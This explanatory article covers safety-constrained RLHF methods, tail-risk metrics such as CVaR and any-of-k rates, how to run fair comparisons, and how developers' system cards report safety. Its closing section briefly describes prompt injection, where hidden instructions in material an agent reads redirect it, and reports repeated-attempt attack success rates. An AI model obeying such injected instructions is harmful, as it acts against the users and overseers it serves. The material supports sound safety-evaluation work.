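In a more independent evaluation on 100 test prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful on 46 and Safe RLHF's less harmful on 29, with 25 ties. The main results don't include any quantile, CVaR, any-of-k rate or worst-of-k cost.

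### One switch or many

CS-RLHF, the method in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, uses the penalty $\lambda\max(\mathbb{E}[c]-d,\,0)$ with a fixed weight $\lambda$. Moving the rectifier inside the average gives a penalty that is at least as large, by Jensen's inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(c-d,\,0)\right]\ \ge\ \max\left(\mathbb{E}[c]-d,\,0\right)$$

The two penalties also behave differently in training. CS-RLHF's penalty depends on the average cost across the dataset. While that average is over the limit, training pushes down the cost of every completion, including safe ones. Once it is within the limit, the penalty disappears, even for unsafe completions. With the rectifier inside the average, the penalty applies only to completions whose own cost is over the limit.

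CS-RLHF's bounded cost model partly protects it against safety compensation. The model outputs a probability of harm between 0 and 1, and values above 0.5 count as unsafe, so an emphatic refusal can't score far below an ordinary one. If the average is at most $d$, the share of unsafe completions is at most $2d$, because each unsafe completion scores above 0.5. A limit of 0.05 therefore allows at most 10% of completions to be unsafe, but at a limit of 0.5 the bound is 100%. The two-prompt example, with its average probability of harm just under 50%, would pass a limit of 0.5 but fail one of 0.05.

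The "certifiable" part is a theorem that the best solution of the penalized problem exceeds the limit by at most $R_{\max}/\lambda$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The proof requires nonnegative rewards. If rewards can range from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$, the bound doubles. With rewards between 0 and 10 and the paper's penalty weight of 20, the average could still exceed its limit by 0.5, which is half the scale. The theorem also assumes perfect optimization.

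A larger weight tightens the bound but makes the model less helpful. At a weight of 30, every response in the paper's test was in the safe region, but many borderline-safe answers lost much of their reward.

### The dispute over per-response enforcement

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives a reason for limiting only the average. Enforcing safety on each sample would require a worst-case constraint over all possible responses, which the paper says would lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". The paper does not test or develop the argument, but the concern is easy to reconstruct. The strict constraint can take the form

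$$\max_{x,y}\,c(x,y)\le d$$

and a maximum depends on a single completion. If the cost model mistakenly gave a harmless refusal the highest score of all, training would concentrate on that refusal and ignore thousands of harmful answers with slightly lower scores. Sampling also finds a different worst completion in each batch, so the direction of training could keep changing.

Peng and colleagues' version of the strict constraint addresses the brittleness objection by using a mean instead of a maximum. It requires the mean rectified cost to be zero, and every violation adds to that mean in proportion to its cost. A false alarm at +15 counts three times as much as a harmful answer at +5, but the other violations still count. Their training runs with this penalty also converged, which is some evidence against brittleness.

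The objection still partly holds because the target is exactly zero. If the cost model wrongly flags even a few of the answers that a helpful model needs to give, the rectified mean can't reach zero without suppressing those answers. RePO's penalty weight then keeps rising until it reaches its cap. This would be a serious problem with the original Safe RLHF cost model, which rejected most of the acceptable responses in the test described earlier. A limit on the average cost is more tolerant of false alarms because low scores elsewhere offset them, but those scores offset real harm too. Requiring $\mathbb{E}[\max(C,0)]\le\varepsilon$ for a small positive $\varepsilon$ would still apply the cost threshold to each completion separately, while allowing for some errors by the cost model.

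CS-RLHF itself penalizes individual responses when it generates answers. In this optional step, the model writes $N$ candidate responses and the software picks the one with the highest value of

$$r(x,y_i)-\lambda\max\left(c(x,y_i)-d,\,0\right)$$

where $r$ is the reward. The paper justifies the change by the inequality above, since the per-response penalty is the more cautious of the two. If at least one candidate is within the limit and $\lambda$ is large enough, the chosen response exceeds the limit by very little. Enforcement is practical here because the software has only $N$ responses to compare. With ten candidates, the paper reports that over 90% of responses were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF.

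*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* also chooses among candidates but scores them by $r-\lambda c$, with $\lambda$ set so that the average cost meets a limit. Lowering a candidate's cost therefore raises its score even when that cost is already below the limit.

Choosing the best of several candidates mainly reduces harm on prompts where only some completions are unsafe. If half the completions for a prompt are unsafe, ten candidates will all be unsafe only 0.1% of the time. If the model always fails on a prompt, there is no safe candidate to choose. Selection with an accurate cost model would therefore make Model B, which fails 1% of the time on every prompt, almost perfectly safe, but would not help Model A on the two prompts where it always fails.

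Human reviewers compared CS-RLHF with three other methods on 1,172 prompts:

| Compared with | CS-RLHF less harmful | Other method less harmful | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 677 | 455 | 40 |
| SACPO | 554 | 509 | 109 |
| P-SACPO | 127 | 97 | 948 |

CS-RLHF clearly outperforms Safe RLHF, but its lead over SACPO is small enough to be due to chance. CS-RLHF changed both the cost model and the penalty, and the paper leaves it to future work to separate their effects, so these results don't show that rectifying the average helped. They also include no tail measure or any-of-k rate.

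### RAD and the missing limit on deterioration

RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), the 2026 method from Chittepu and colleagues, aims for a model whose cost quantiles are all at or below those of a reference model. That condition is often out of reach, so the constraint in training is looser:

$$\int_0^1\max\left(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q),\,0\right)dq\ \ge\ \kappa$$

The left side adds up the improvements over all quantiles and counts any deterioration as zero. Suppose half of the reference model's completions have a cost of −5 and half have a cost of +5, while the new model's costs are −15 and +8. The lower half improves by 10 points and the upper half gets worse by 3. The integral counts only the improvement, which averages 5 points over all quantiles, so the new model meets the constraint with $\kappa=5$ even though its unsafe completions are more harmful than the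 reference model's and just as common.

An expected-cost limit of −5 would be stricter in this case, because the mean falls only from 0 to −3.5 and the new model would fail. The same holds in general, because the improvements that RAD counts equal the reduction in mean cost plus the deterioration that it ignores. Any model that lowers the mean by $\kappa$ therefore meets RAD's unweighted constraint, but a model can meet that constraint without lowering the mean as much. In the RAD experiment, the reference mean was about zero, $\kappa$ was 10 and the Safe RLHF limit was −10, so every model that met the Safe RLHF limit would also have met the unweighted RAD constraint.

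The constraint also gives little incentive to repair a tail that has become worse. Lowering the new model's +8 to +6 would leave the total at 5, because +6 is still above the reference's +5, whereas lowering its −15 to −17 would raise the total to 6. RAD's training algorithm partly offsets this, because a completion receives credit for each improved quantile at or above its own cost. Lower-cost completions therefore never receive less credit than higher-cost ones, and training can still shift probability away from the tail.

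The paper's guarantee does take account of this gap. It promises a reduction of $\kappa$ only if deterioration vanishes, which the researchers say typically happens as training converges. A direct remedy would be a second constraint,

$$\int_0^1\max\left(Q_{\text{new}}(q)-Q_{\text{ref}}(q),\,0\right)dq\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

which the new model in the example would fail for any $\varepsilon$ below 1.5.

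### How quantile weighting changes the result

RAD can also multiply each quantile's improvement by a weight $w(q)$ before adding them up. Larger weights on high quantiles make the tail count for more. Applied to the two-value example, the weightings give:

| Weighting | Improvement counted | Deterioration ignored | Change in weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 lower |
| Linear, $2q$ | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 lower |
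| Power, $3q^2$ | 1.25 | 2.63 | 1.38 higher |
| CVaR of the worst 10% | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 higher |

The CVaR weighting solves the problem here because it counts no improvement, so the new model fails the constraint at any positive $\kappa$. The power weighting does not fully solve it, because it still counts 1.25 points of improvement even though the weighted cost has gone up. Even with the CVaR weighting, improvement in one part of the worst 10% can hide deterioration in another.

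The table shows the power weighting that the researchers used. Its weighted cost equals the expected highest cost among three random draws from the pooled distribution. Each draw has its own prompt, so this is not the worst-of-3 cost.

Chittepu and colleagues trained seven versions of RAD on Qwen2.5-3B, three times each, and compared them with Safe RLHF. The prompts came from the BeaverTails test set and from HarmBench, which was not used in training. In the two middle columns below, a positive number means a lower cost for RAD, and the ± values are standard deviations over the three runs. The weights are not normalized, so sizes in the third column can't be compared between rows. The HarmBench column shows how often GPT-4o-mini judged RAD's response less harmful and how often it judged Safe RLHF's less harmful.

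| RAD version | Safe share, BeaverTails | Advantage on mean cost | Advantage on its own weighted cost | HarmBench, RAD and Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92% | +7.9 ± 11.2 | +7.9 ± 11.2 | 38.0% and 39.8% |
| VaR | 88% | −66.1 ± 46.7 | −3.0 ± 10.9 | 39.6% and 31.8% |
| CVaR | 97% | −12.5 ± 2.8 | +56.6 ± 10.4 | 28.6% and 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | −7.3 ± 7.6 | −0.5 ± 11.6 | 34.2% and 28.9% |
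| Wang | 96% | +5.7 ± 5.0 | +27.9 ± 15.0 | 24.7% and 25.5% |
| Power | 96% | −3.5 ± 6.3 | +9.5 ± 8.7 | 30.4% and 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | +8.2 ± 11.0 | +22.2 ± 10.0 | 28.0% and 19.9% |

Safe RLHF's responses were safe 93% of the time, and the reference model's 55% of the time. The uniform and VaR versions of RAD gave fewer safe responses than Safe RLHF, although the paper concludes that RAD models consistently give more than the baselines. The uniform version's results suggest that comparing whole distributions did little by itself, as expected from the mathematics. Emphasizing the tail seems to have made more difference.

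Comparing RAD versions with one another is also fairer than comparing them with Safe RLHF, because the Safe RLHF model was trained with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. The power version has the steadiest lead on HarmBench, where its win rate varied by only about 2 points between runs. The CVaR version's lead there is well within the variation between runs, and its BeaverTails responses also received lower helpfulness scores from the reward model than Safe RLHF's did.

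The paper reports the difference between improvement and deterioration but not each separately, so its results can't directly show whether parts of any model's tail became worse. The CVaR version's average cost over the worst 10% fell well below the reference model's, so it did not repeat the failure in the two-value example. The paper gives no tail cost for the uniform version, which is the most exposed to that failure.

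The safe shares may also depend on an arbitrary line between safe and unsafe. The loss that the paper gives for its cost model contains only comparisons, and without safety labels the line would be as arbitrary as in HC-RLHF. However, the researchers also say they followed the Safe RLHF procedure, which adds those labels.

### Training on the worst completions to each prompt

RAD pools costs across prompts, while CVaR training considers each prompt separately. Liu and colleagues build on Risk-Averse RLHF (RA-RLHF), which Chaudhary and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its objective is

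$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}\left(G(x,Y)\right)\right]$$

where $G$ is the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With $\alpha=0.1$, training improves the average of the worst 10% of completions to each prompt. This is an objective and not a constraint, so it sets no required level of safety, and safe prompts can still offset unsafe ones.

RA-RLHF ranks sampled completions by reward and trains on the lowest. To match the objective exactly, it would have to rank each completion only against others for the same prompt, because ranking a mixed batch gives the tail pooled across prompts. Liu and colleagues avoid ranking by training a second network to predict a threshold for each prompt. The threshold rises if fewer than a share $\alpha$ of completions score below it and falls if more do, so it settles at the edge of the tail. The language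 model learns mainly from how far completions fall below that threshold.

They also make $\alpha$ an input to the language model, so that a user can choose how cautious it should be without retraining. The single adjustable model performed almost as well as separate models trained for each value of $\alpha$. Another language model comparing responses on the harm task chose the separate models' responses 52.5% to 56.4% of the time.

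The main experiments use Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters. In the harm task, the only goal is to lower the cost, so the results do not show whether the model stayed helpful. The main text reports CVaR without specifying whether the tail is taken within each prompt, as in training, or over all completions together. These two figures can differ greatly, as in the earlier 20-prompt example.

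### When a lower tail costs performance

Penalizing the tail more heavily does not guarantee that it will shrink. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) studied this in simulated robots. In its navigation tasks, a robot tries to reach goals while avoiding hazards, and each violation adds to the episode's cost. The budget is 25 per episode, and the paper defines a policy (the robot's learned behaviour) as tail-safe if the worst 10 of 100 test episodes have an average cost of 25 or less.

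One study tested five standard algorithms that limit expected cost, in nine combinations of algorithm and navigation task. The worst episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Only one combination fit the description in the paper's title, staying within the budget on average but exceeding it in the worst episodes. The other eight exceeded the budget on average too. The one that fit had a mean cost of 19 and a tail cost of 139. Its return, the reward earned over an episode, was only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best algorithms on the same task.

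The researchers then tried four stricter approaches in 38 training runs. One learned which states still had a safe way forward. Another included the remaining budget in the robot's input, a third raised the penalty according to recent bad episodes, and the last predicted the distribution of future costs. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero while the tail cost stayed above five times the budget. None of the 17 results plotted for the main task was tail-safe.

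In simulated walking and running with a speed limit, by contrast, a method that targets CVaR brought the tail within budget on the two tasks with the worst initial tails, without losing most of its return. Ordinary average-cost methods did the same when given a lower internal budget, so controlling the tail did not require a tail objective in these tasks.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that tail costs can fall when the policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. Such episodes were common in locomotion tasks but rare in tasks with dense hazards. They tested the idea further by varying the number of hazards, but used only one random seed.

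Unlike these robots, a language model can nearly always refuse. Refusal may be the only safe answer to a request for a poison recipe, and a strong tail penalty then lowers reward with no way to recover it. But an ambiguous medical question has a safe and helpful answer, which the model could learn to give under the penalty. A comparison of tail costs should therefore also report helpfulness, preferably by type of prompt.

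The robot evaluation also closely resembles greedy decoding. Each policy took its average action instead of sampling one, and each episode used a new layout, so most of the measured variation probably came from differences between layouts. The results therefore provide little evidence about how often a policy would fail if it repeatedly faced the same layout.

### Winning on one's own metric

If each method does best only on the metric it optimizes, the choice of metric determines which method ranks highest. Liu and colleagues tested this most directly by training RA-RLHF at several tail sizes and evaluating each model at other sizes. The table shows costs on the harm task, with the sign reversed from the paper so that lower is safer.

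| Trained on | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | −8.48 | −8.68 | −9.06 | −9.14 |
| Worst 50% | −5.75 | −7.49 | −8.87 | −9.10 |
| Worst 90% | −5.57 | −6.62 | −7.55 | −8.74 |

The model trained on the worst 10% was the safest of the three in every column, though its lead over the model trained on the worst 90% shrank from 2.9 points to 0.4 as the evaluation moved towards the ordinary average. A well-optimized model trained on the worst 90% should be hard to beat on the worst 80%, so some of the difference may reflect how well training worked rather than the choice of objective.

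In a task that rewarded positive film reviews, the order did reverse. The model trained on the worst 10% scored higher than the one trained on the worst 90% when tested on the worst 20% of outcomes (0.66 versus 0.29), but lower on the worst 80% (0.79 versus 0.89). Scores varied by about 0.25 between runs, so the difference on the worst 80% could easily be due to chance.

RAD's results partly support the idea. Five of its seven versions beat Safe RLHF on their own weighted cost, but only three did on mean cost. The paper does not evaluate each version on the other versions' weightings, so it can't show whether training for CVaR gives the lowest CVaR.

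CS-RLHF outscored Safe RLHF in each of these comparisons, but the size of its advantage depended on the judge. CS-RLHF's own cost model rated its responses safe on 106 of 120 jailbreak prompts, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. In the 1,000-prompt test described earlier, CS-RLHF gave more safe responses than Safe RLHF under both the new cost model (898 to 786) and the original one (230 to 94). Human reviewers scored both models on XSTest, an outside benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. CS-RLHF scored 0.917 and Safe RLHF 0.887, a much smaller gap than on the jailbreak prompts.

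None of these papers compares any of HC-RLHF, CS-RLHF, RAD and CVaR training with another, and none includes an any-of-k rate or worst-of-k cost in its main results. The first three all use Safe RLHF as a baseline, but their starting models, prompts and cost models differ. Qwen2.5-3B reportedly gave about 97% safe responses after training with either HC-RLHF or the CVaR version of RAD, but the two papers used separately trained cost models, so these figures don't show that the methods are equally safe.

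The missing data would have been easy to collect. RAD already samples two completions per prompt during training, although it pools their costs. Sampling two completions per test prompt would have given an any-of-2 rate for every version.

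## Running and reporting a fair comparison of training methods

Sampling more completions per prompt would fill the gaps in these papers but would not by itself make a comparison fair. One method can look safer because it refuses more, or because the evaluator picked the metric after seeing the results. An evaluator has to take the steps below in order.

### Start from the decision

Each metric answers a different practical question, so the evaluator should write down the decision first and choose the main metric to fit it.

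| What the decision depends on | Main metric | What to fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| How many harmful outputs a service will produce | Aggregate rate, with prompts weighted as in use | The share of each kind of prompt in real traffic |
| Whether a user who keeps asking will get harmful help | Any-of-k rate | The number of attempts, $k$ |
| Whether the model fails a particular group or topic | High quantiles of $p(x)$ on the relevant prompts | The prompts and the quantile |
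| How severe the worst outputs are | CVaR, worst-of-k cost or rectified cost | The tail size and the cost model |

The weights in the first row can determine which method appears safer. Suppose that ordinary prompts make up 97% of use, sensitive ones 2.9% and jailbreaks 0.1%. Method X responds harmfully to 0.01%, 0.5% and 10% of these prompts, respectively, and Method Y responds harmfully to 0.01%, 0.8% and 2%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each kind, X's harmful rate is 3.5% and Y's is 0.9%. In use, X would produce 342 harmful outputs per million prompts and Y would produce 349. Y's large advantage on jailbreaks does not quite offset its small disadvantage on sensitive prompts, which are 29 times as common.

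If the decision depends on whether any harm occurs at all, the evaluator needs the aggregate risk defined earlier instead. In an example from Angell and colleagues, a model receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. It would produce one harmful output a day on average, but none on about 37% of days.

Estimating high quantiles of $p(x)$ requires many completions per prompt. If a model fails 2% of the time on every prompt in a topic, the true 95% quantile is 2%. With only ten completions per prompt, about 18% of the prompts will have at least one failure, so the estimated 95% quantile will usually be 10%. The evaluator can remove this inflation by drawing fresh completions for the prompts that look worst and estimating their $p(x)$ from the fresh completions alone.

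Fixing the main metric in advance also prevents choosing one later because it gives a favourable result. If two equally safe methods were compared on eight independent metrics, at least one metric would show a difference at the 5% level 34% of the time. Metrics computed from the same completions are correlated, which lowers that figure but doesn't remove the risk. The other metrics still belong in the report, labelled as secondary.

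### Match the methods on helpfulness

Every constrained method has a setting that trades helpfulness for safety, and these settings have no common scale. Safe RLHF limits the mean cost, RAD requires a total improvement over a reference model, and SACPO uses a fixed weight. If each method is compared at the setting its authors chose, differences in the results reflect both how good the methods are and how cautious the authors were.

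A better approach is to train each method at several limits and compare the resulting curves. The scores below are invented.

| Method and limit | Helpfulness score | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| X, loose | 62 | 9% |
| X, medium | 58 | 5% |
| X, strict | 50 | 2% |
| Y, loose | 56 | 6% |
| Y, medium | 52 | 3% |
| Y, strict | 44 | 2% |

At the medium limits, Y looks safer than X, with a harmful rate of 3% against 5%, but it is also less helpful. A straight line between X's medium and strict results gives X a harmful rate of 2.75% at a helpfulness score of 52, slightly below Y's rate. At a score of 56, X's rate is 4.25% and Y's is 6%.

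A developer could achieve any point on the straight line by sending a random share of prompts to one model and the rest to the other. For the any-of-k rate, this works only if repeated attempts at the same prompt always go to the same model. If each attempt could go to either model, the rate would usually be above the line.

When two curves cross, neither method is better overall, and the choice depends on how much helpfulness the developer needs. If training at several limits costs too much, the evaluator can tune each method to about the same helpfulness and compare harm at that single point.

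In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) trace a curve of this kind for safety instructions, which tell a model to refuse dangerous requests. They optimized an instruction for the small model Gemma 3 1B, using 16 values of a weight that controls how strongly the instruction affects harmless requests. For each version, they measured how often attacks succeeded and how often the model refused harmless requests. They used separate sets of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts for optimization, candidate selection and the final test. The separate test set matters because an attack success rate of 14% on 100 prompts has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so the setting that scores best of the 16 will do so partly by luck.

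Helpfulness scores should come from harmless prompts. A reward model may give a low helpfulness score to a response that refuses to provide a poison recipe, and matching methods on such scores would penalize the method that refuses correctly.

### Measure wrongful refusals

A model that refuses everything has aggregate and any-of-k harmful rates of zero and a very low worst-of-k cost. General helpfulness scores may miss milder over-refusal, because most ordinary prompts don't look dangerous. The evaluator therefore needs a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

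At Dherin and colleagues' starting point, removing the original safety instruction raised the attack success rate from 13.8% to 26.5% but lowered the wrongful refusal rate from 19.6% to 11.6%. Someone who saw only the attack results would miss this trade-off and conclude that the instruction simply made the model better.

A small change in the rate of wrongful refusals can affect many people. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and a new method lowers the rate of harmful answers to those prompts by 5 percentage points but refuses an additional 1% of all harmless prompts. Per million prompts, it prevents 50 harmful answers and adds 9,990 wrongful refusals. It would add far fewer if the extra refusals affected only borderline questions, so refusal results also need to be weighted by how often each type of prompt occurs in use.

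Refusals, like harm, can be concentrated on a few prompts or spread across many. If a model refuses every harmless prompt 5% of the time, only 0.25% of users who try twice will fail to get an answer. If it always refuses the same 5% of prompts, retrying doesn't help. The evaluator should therefore report the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses at least once and the share it refuses every time.

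### Keep everything else the same

The methods should start from the same model and train on the same data, with equal effort spent tuning each. At test time, they need the same prompts, system instructions, $k$, sampling settings and length limit. The evaluator must also decide whether to test the model alone or the whole service, including any filters that block harmful text. Testing the model alone isolates the effect of training, but a release decision depends on how the whole service behaves.

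The main judge should be one that no method used in training, and people should check its errors separately for each method. Judges sometimes return no usable verdict. For example, Zhang excluded 4.6% of verdicts because software could not read them. Missing verdicts affect per-prompt metrics more than averages, since a prompt with eight usable verdicts has fewer chances to show a failure than one with ten. The evaluator should rerun the judge on the completions that lack a usable verdict, or use the same smaller $k$ for every prompt.

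Comparing training methods requires several runs of each, though choosing between two finished models does not. In the RAD experiment, the uniform version's lead over Safe RLHF on mean cost was smaller than its standard deviation across three runs. Three runs per method may still be too few. If the method made no difference, all 20 ways of dividing six results into two groups of three would be equally likely. In 2 of those 20, every run of one method beats every run of the other, so the two-sided p-value from a permutation test cannot fall below 10%. With four runs per method, it can reach 2.9%.

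### Error bars need whole prompts

Suppose an evaluator trains one model with method A and another with method B until they are equally helpful, then samples ten completions from each model for each of 300 prompts. The judge's results below are invented.

| Unsafe completions out of ten | Prompts under A | Prompts under B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 264 | 276 |
| 1 | 28 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 |
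| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 |

B has 92 unsafe completions out of 3,000, or 3.1%. Treating all 3,000 as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.4% to 3.7%, which is far too narrow. Four prompts account for 40 of the 92 failures, and another random set of 300 prompts might easily have included two such prompts or seven. An interval based on the variation between prompts runs from 1.5% to 4.6%.

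The ten completions to one prompt are independent evidence about $p(x)$ for that prompt. They are not independent evidence about the population of prompts, because they all share the same $x$. Once the first completion to a prompt is unsafe, the second is more likely to be unsafe too. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the verdicts on two completions to the same prompt, the variance of the aggregate rate exceeds the naive figure by a factor of

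$$1+(k-1)\rho,\qquad \rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[p(x)]}{H(1-H)}$$

The correlation can be high in practice. In the first round of Safe RLHF annotation data, described earlier, the counts of matching and mixed pairs imply that $\rho$ is about 0.69. With ten completions per prompt, the factor would be 7.2, so 3,000 completions would be equivalent to about 415 independent ones. A naive interval would be 2.7 times too narrow.

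Bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling the data, gives suitable intervals for most of the metrics:

1. Draw 300 prompts at random from the 300, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each draw, keep all ten completions from A and all ten from B.
3. Calculate each metric for both methods, and the difference between them.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

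Also resampling completions within each prompt would bias the any-of-k rate. A prompt with one unsafe completion in ten would lose it in 35% of the resamples and be counted as safe. If the set contains several wordings of one request, the evaluator should resample all of them together, since they tend to fail together.

Zhang warns that intervals computed by resampling prompts, when based on one response per prompt, leave out randomness in the responses and the judge. However, if the responses are sampled independently, the intervals already include most of that randomness, because each prompt has its own sampled response and verdict. Resampling prompts cannot reveal an error that affects all of them, such as an overly strict judge or an unlucky training run.

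The bootstrap also fails for the highest $p(x)$, since no resample can contain a prompt worse than the worst one tested. If the prompts are the whole population of interest, such as a fixed list of questions that a medical service must handle, resampling them makes no sense. The only uncertainty is then about the completions, so the single-prompt methods apply.

### A paired test of the any-of-k rate

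In the same example, 36 prompts produced at least one unsafe completion under A and 24 under B, so the any-of-10 rates are 12% and 8%. To test the difference, the evaluator needs to know which prompts these were under A and under B.

| | B safe in all ten | B unsafe at least once |
|---|---|---|
| **A safe in all ten** | 252 | 12 |
| **A unsafe at least once** | 24 | 12 |

The 264 prompts on which the methods agree don't favour either one. On the other 36, only one method failed, and it was A on 24 of them. If the methods were equally safe by this measure, each of these prompts would be as likely to count against B as against A, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 12, in either direction, is

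$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{12}\binom{36}{i}\left(\frac12\right)^{36}\approx 0.065$$

This is the exact version of McNemar's test. The p-value, about 0.07, is weak evidence that B is safer over ten attempts. It is not evidence that the two are equally safe, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 8 percentage points. If 8% of all prompts really failed only under A and 4% only under B, the evaluator would need roughly 600 prompts for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05.

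The result also depends on individual verdicts. If the judge had flagged one more of A's completions, on a prompt where only B had failed, the split would have been 24 to 11 and the p-value 0.04. Before relying on a borderline result, an evaluator should therefore have people check the disputed prompts without knowing which method each completion came from.

A test that ignored the pairing would give a p-value of about 0.10. Pairing helps more when the methods fail on more of the same prompts. If 24 prompts failed under both methods, 12 only under A and none only under B, the rates would still be 12% and 8%, but the p-value would be 0.0005. Readers can't reproduce the test from the two rates alone, so a report should give all four counts.

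The same logic works for worst-of-k cost and other graded scores. The evaluator swaps the labels A and B on a random selection of prompts, recalculates the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these differences at least as large as the original difference.

### A reporting template

The template below uses the same example, with invented figures for cost, helpfulness and refusals.

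| Item | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate harmful rate (95% interval) | 1.6% (1.0–2.2%) | 3.1% (1.5–4.6%) |
| Any-of-2 rate | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| Any-of-3 rate | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| Any-of-5 rate | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| Any-of-10 rate (95% interval) | 12.0% (8.3–15.7%) | 8.0% (4.9–11.1%) |
| Prompts with at least half of completions unsafe | 0 of 300 | 8 of 300 |
| Most unsafe completions on one prompt | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
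| Mean worst-of-10 cost, negatives set to zero | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Helpfulness on harmless prompts, out of 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Harmless prompts refused at least once in ten | 9% | 6% |
| Harmless prompts refused all ten times | 1% | 3% |

The ranking on the any-of-k rate changes at about $k=4$. A is safer for users who ask once or twice and has no prompt on which it usually fails. B has fewer prompts that fail within ten attempts, but it fails more often and more severely on those prompts. On these figures, A is the better choice for a service whose users rarely retry, but a report that gave only the any-of-10 rate would have made B look better.

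The full report should plot the any-of-k curve and the distribution of $p(x)$, and give an interval for each difference as well as for each method. Overlapping intervals, like the two for the any-of-10 rate, do not show that two paired results are equal. The measured curves are less than a point apart from $k=3$ to $k=5$, so the true curves could cross elsewhere or might not cross at all.

The report also needs the source and weighting of the prompts, the sampling settings, the number of training runs and the judge's error rates. Zhang recommends releasing the exact text of the judge's instructions. The report should also give the cut-off for counting a completion as harmful. For example, Angell and colleagues' judge scores harm in steps from 0 to 1, and they count 0.75 and above as harmful. The most useful attachment is a file with the number of unsafe completions for each prompt under each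 method. Other researchers can use it to calculate every safe-or-unsafe metric and run the paired test, and the evaluator doesn't have to publish any harmful text.

### Common errors and their symptoms

Many mistakes leave traces that a reader can find without access to the raw data.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Putting the pooled harmful rate into the any-of-k formula | The any-of-k rate equals $1-(1-H)^k$ almost exactly |
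| Counting completions as independent | The interval for $H$ matches a sample of $nk$ and keeps shrinking as $k$ grows |
| Giving methods different numbers of attempts | The text or appendix lists a different $k$ for each method |
| Choosing prompts on which one model failed | That model improves sharply when sampled again |
| Scoring with the cost model used in training | The lead shrinks or vanishes under another judge |
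| Ignoring the judge's false positives | The any-of-k rate also climbs with $k$ on answers that people have checked as safe |
| Comparing methods at different levels of helpfulness | The safest method is also the least helpful |
| Leaving out harmless prompts | The report has no refusal rate, or only one from harmful prompts |
| Treating one training run as the method | The table has no spread across runs |
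| Choosing the metric afterwards | The report gives one unusual $k$ or tail size and no curve |

Some of these signs can also appear in a fair comparison. An any-of-k rate close to $1-(1-H)^k$ is correct if harm is spread evenly across prompts, and a safer method may have to give up some helpfulness. These signs are reasons to ask for the counts behind the result.

### What developers report

AI companies publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a model before release. Recent cards include averages for some risks and any-of-k rates for others.

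OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the safe completion rate, an aggregate measure, as the primary metric for its benchmarks of challenging conversations. OpenAI built these benchmarks around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and cautions that the error rates don't represent average traffic. This selection can also favour a new model over the old ones, as explained earlier. On a separate set of jailbreak prompts, OpenAI expects earlier models to score lower because the prompts were designed to break them. The card gives 95% intervals for those results, and half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.

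For simulated conversations about mental health, the card reports the share of the assistant's messages that comply with policy. By that measure, a conversation with one harmful message among 20 counts as 95% safe. The per-conversation equivalent would be the share of conversations with any harmful message.

The card uses the stricter scoring rule for multi-turn jailbreaks. With a budget of $n$ attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them, so the score is one minus an any-of-$n$ failure rate. The earlier formula for repeated samples of one prompt does not apply because the attacker adapts during the attack.

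OpenAI also reports repeated-attempt figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. On 1,810 attacks collected by the security firm Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI averaged these chances across the behaviours that attackers tried to cause, rather than reporting a pooled rate. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.2 did not show how attack success changed over repeated attempts.

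Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 summarizes responses to ordinary harmful requests with a single-turn harmless response rate. This rate was slightly lower than Opus 5's, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. The card also reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests. In tests of security work by agents, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use tasks more often than any other model tested but also refused malicious requests least often, so reporting only one of these two results would be misleading.

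Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.1 reports an average of this kind. The overall harmless response rate rose from 97.27% for the previous model to 98.76%, so the harmful share fell by more than half. Under the bounds derived earlier, the any-of-3 rate could still have risen.

Anthropic also reports prompt-injection results for repeated attempts. VentureBeat describes a test of Claude Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments, with ten attempts in each. The system card gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded.

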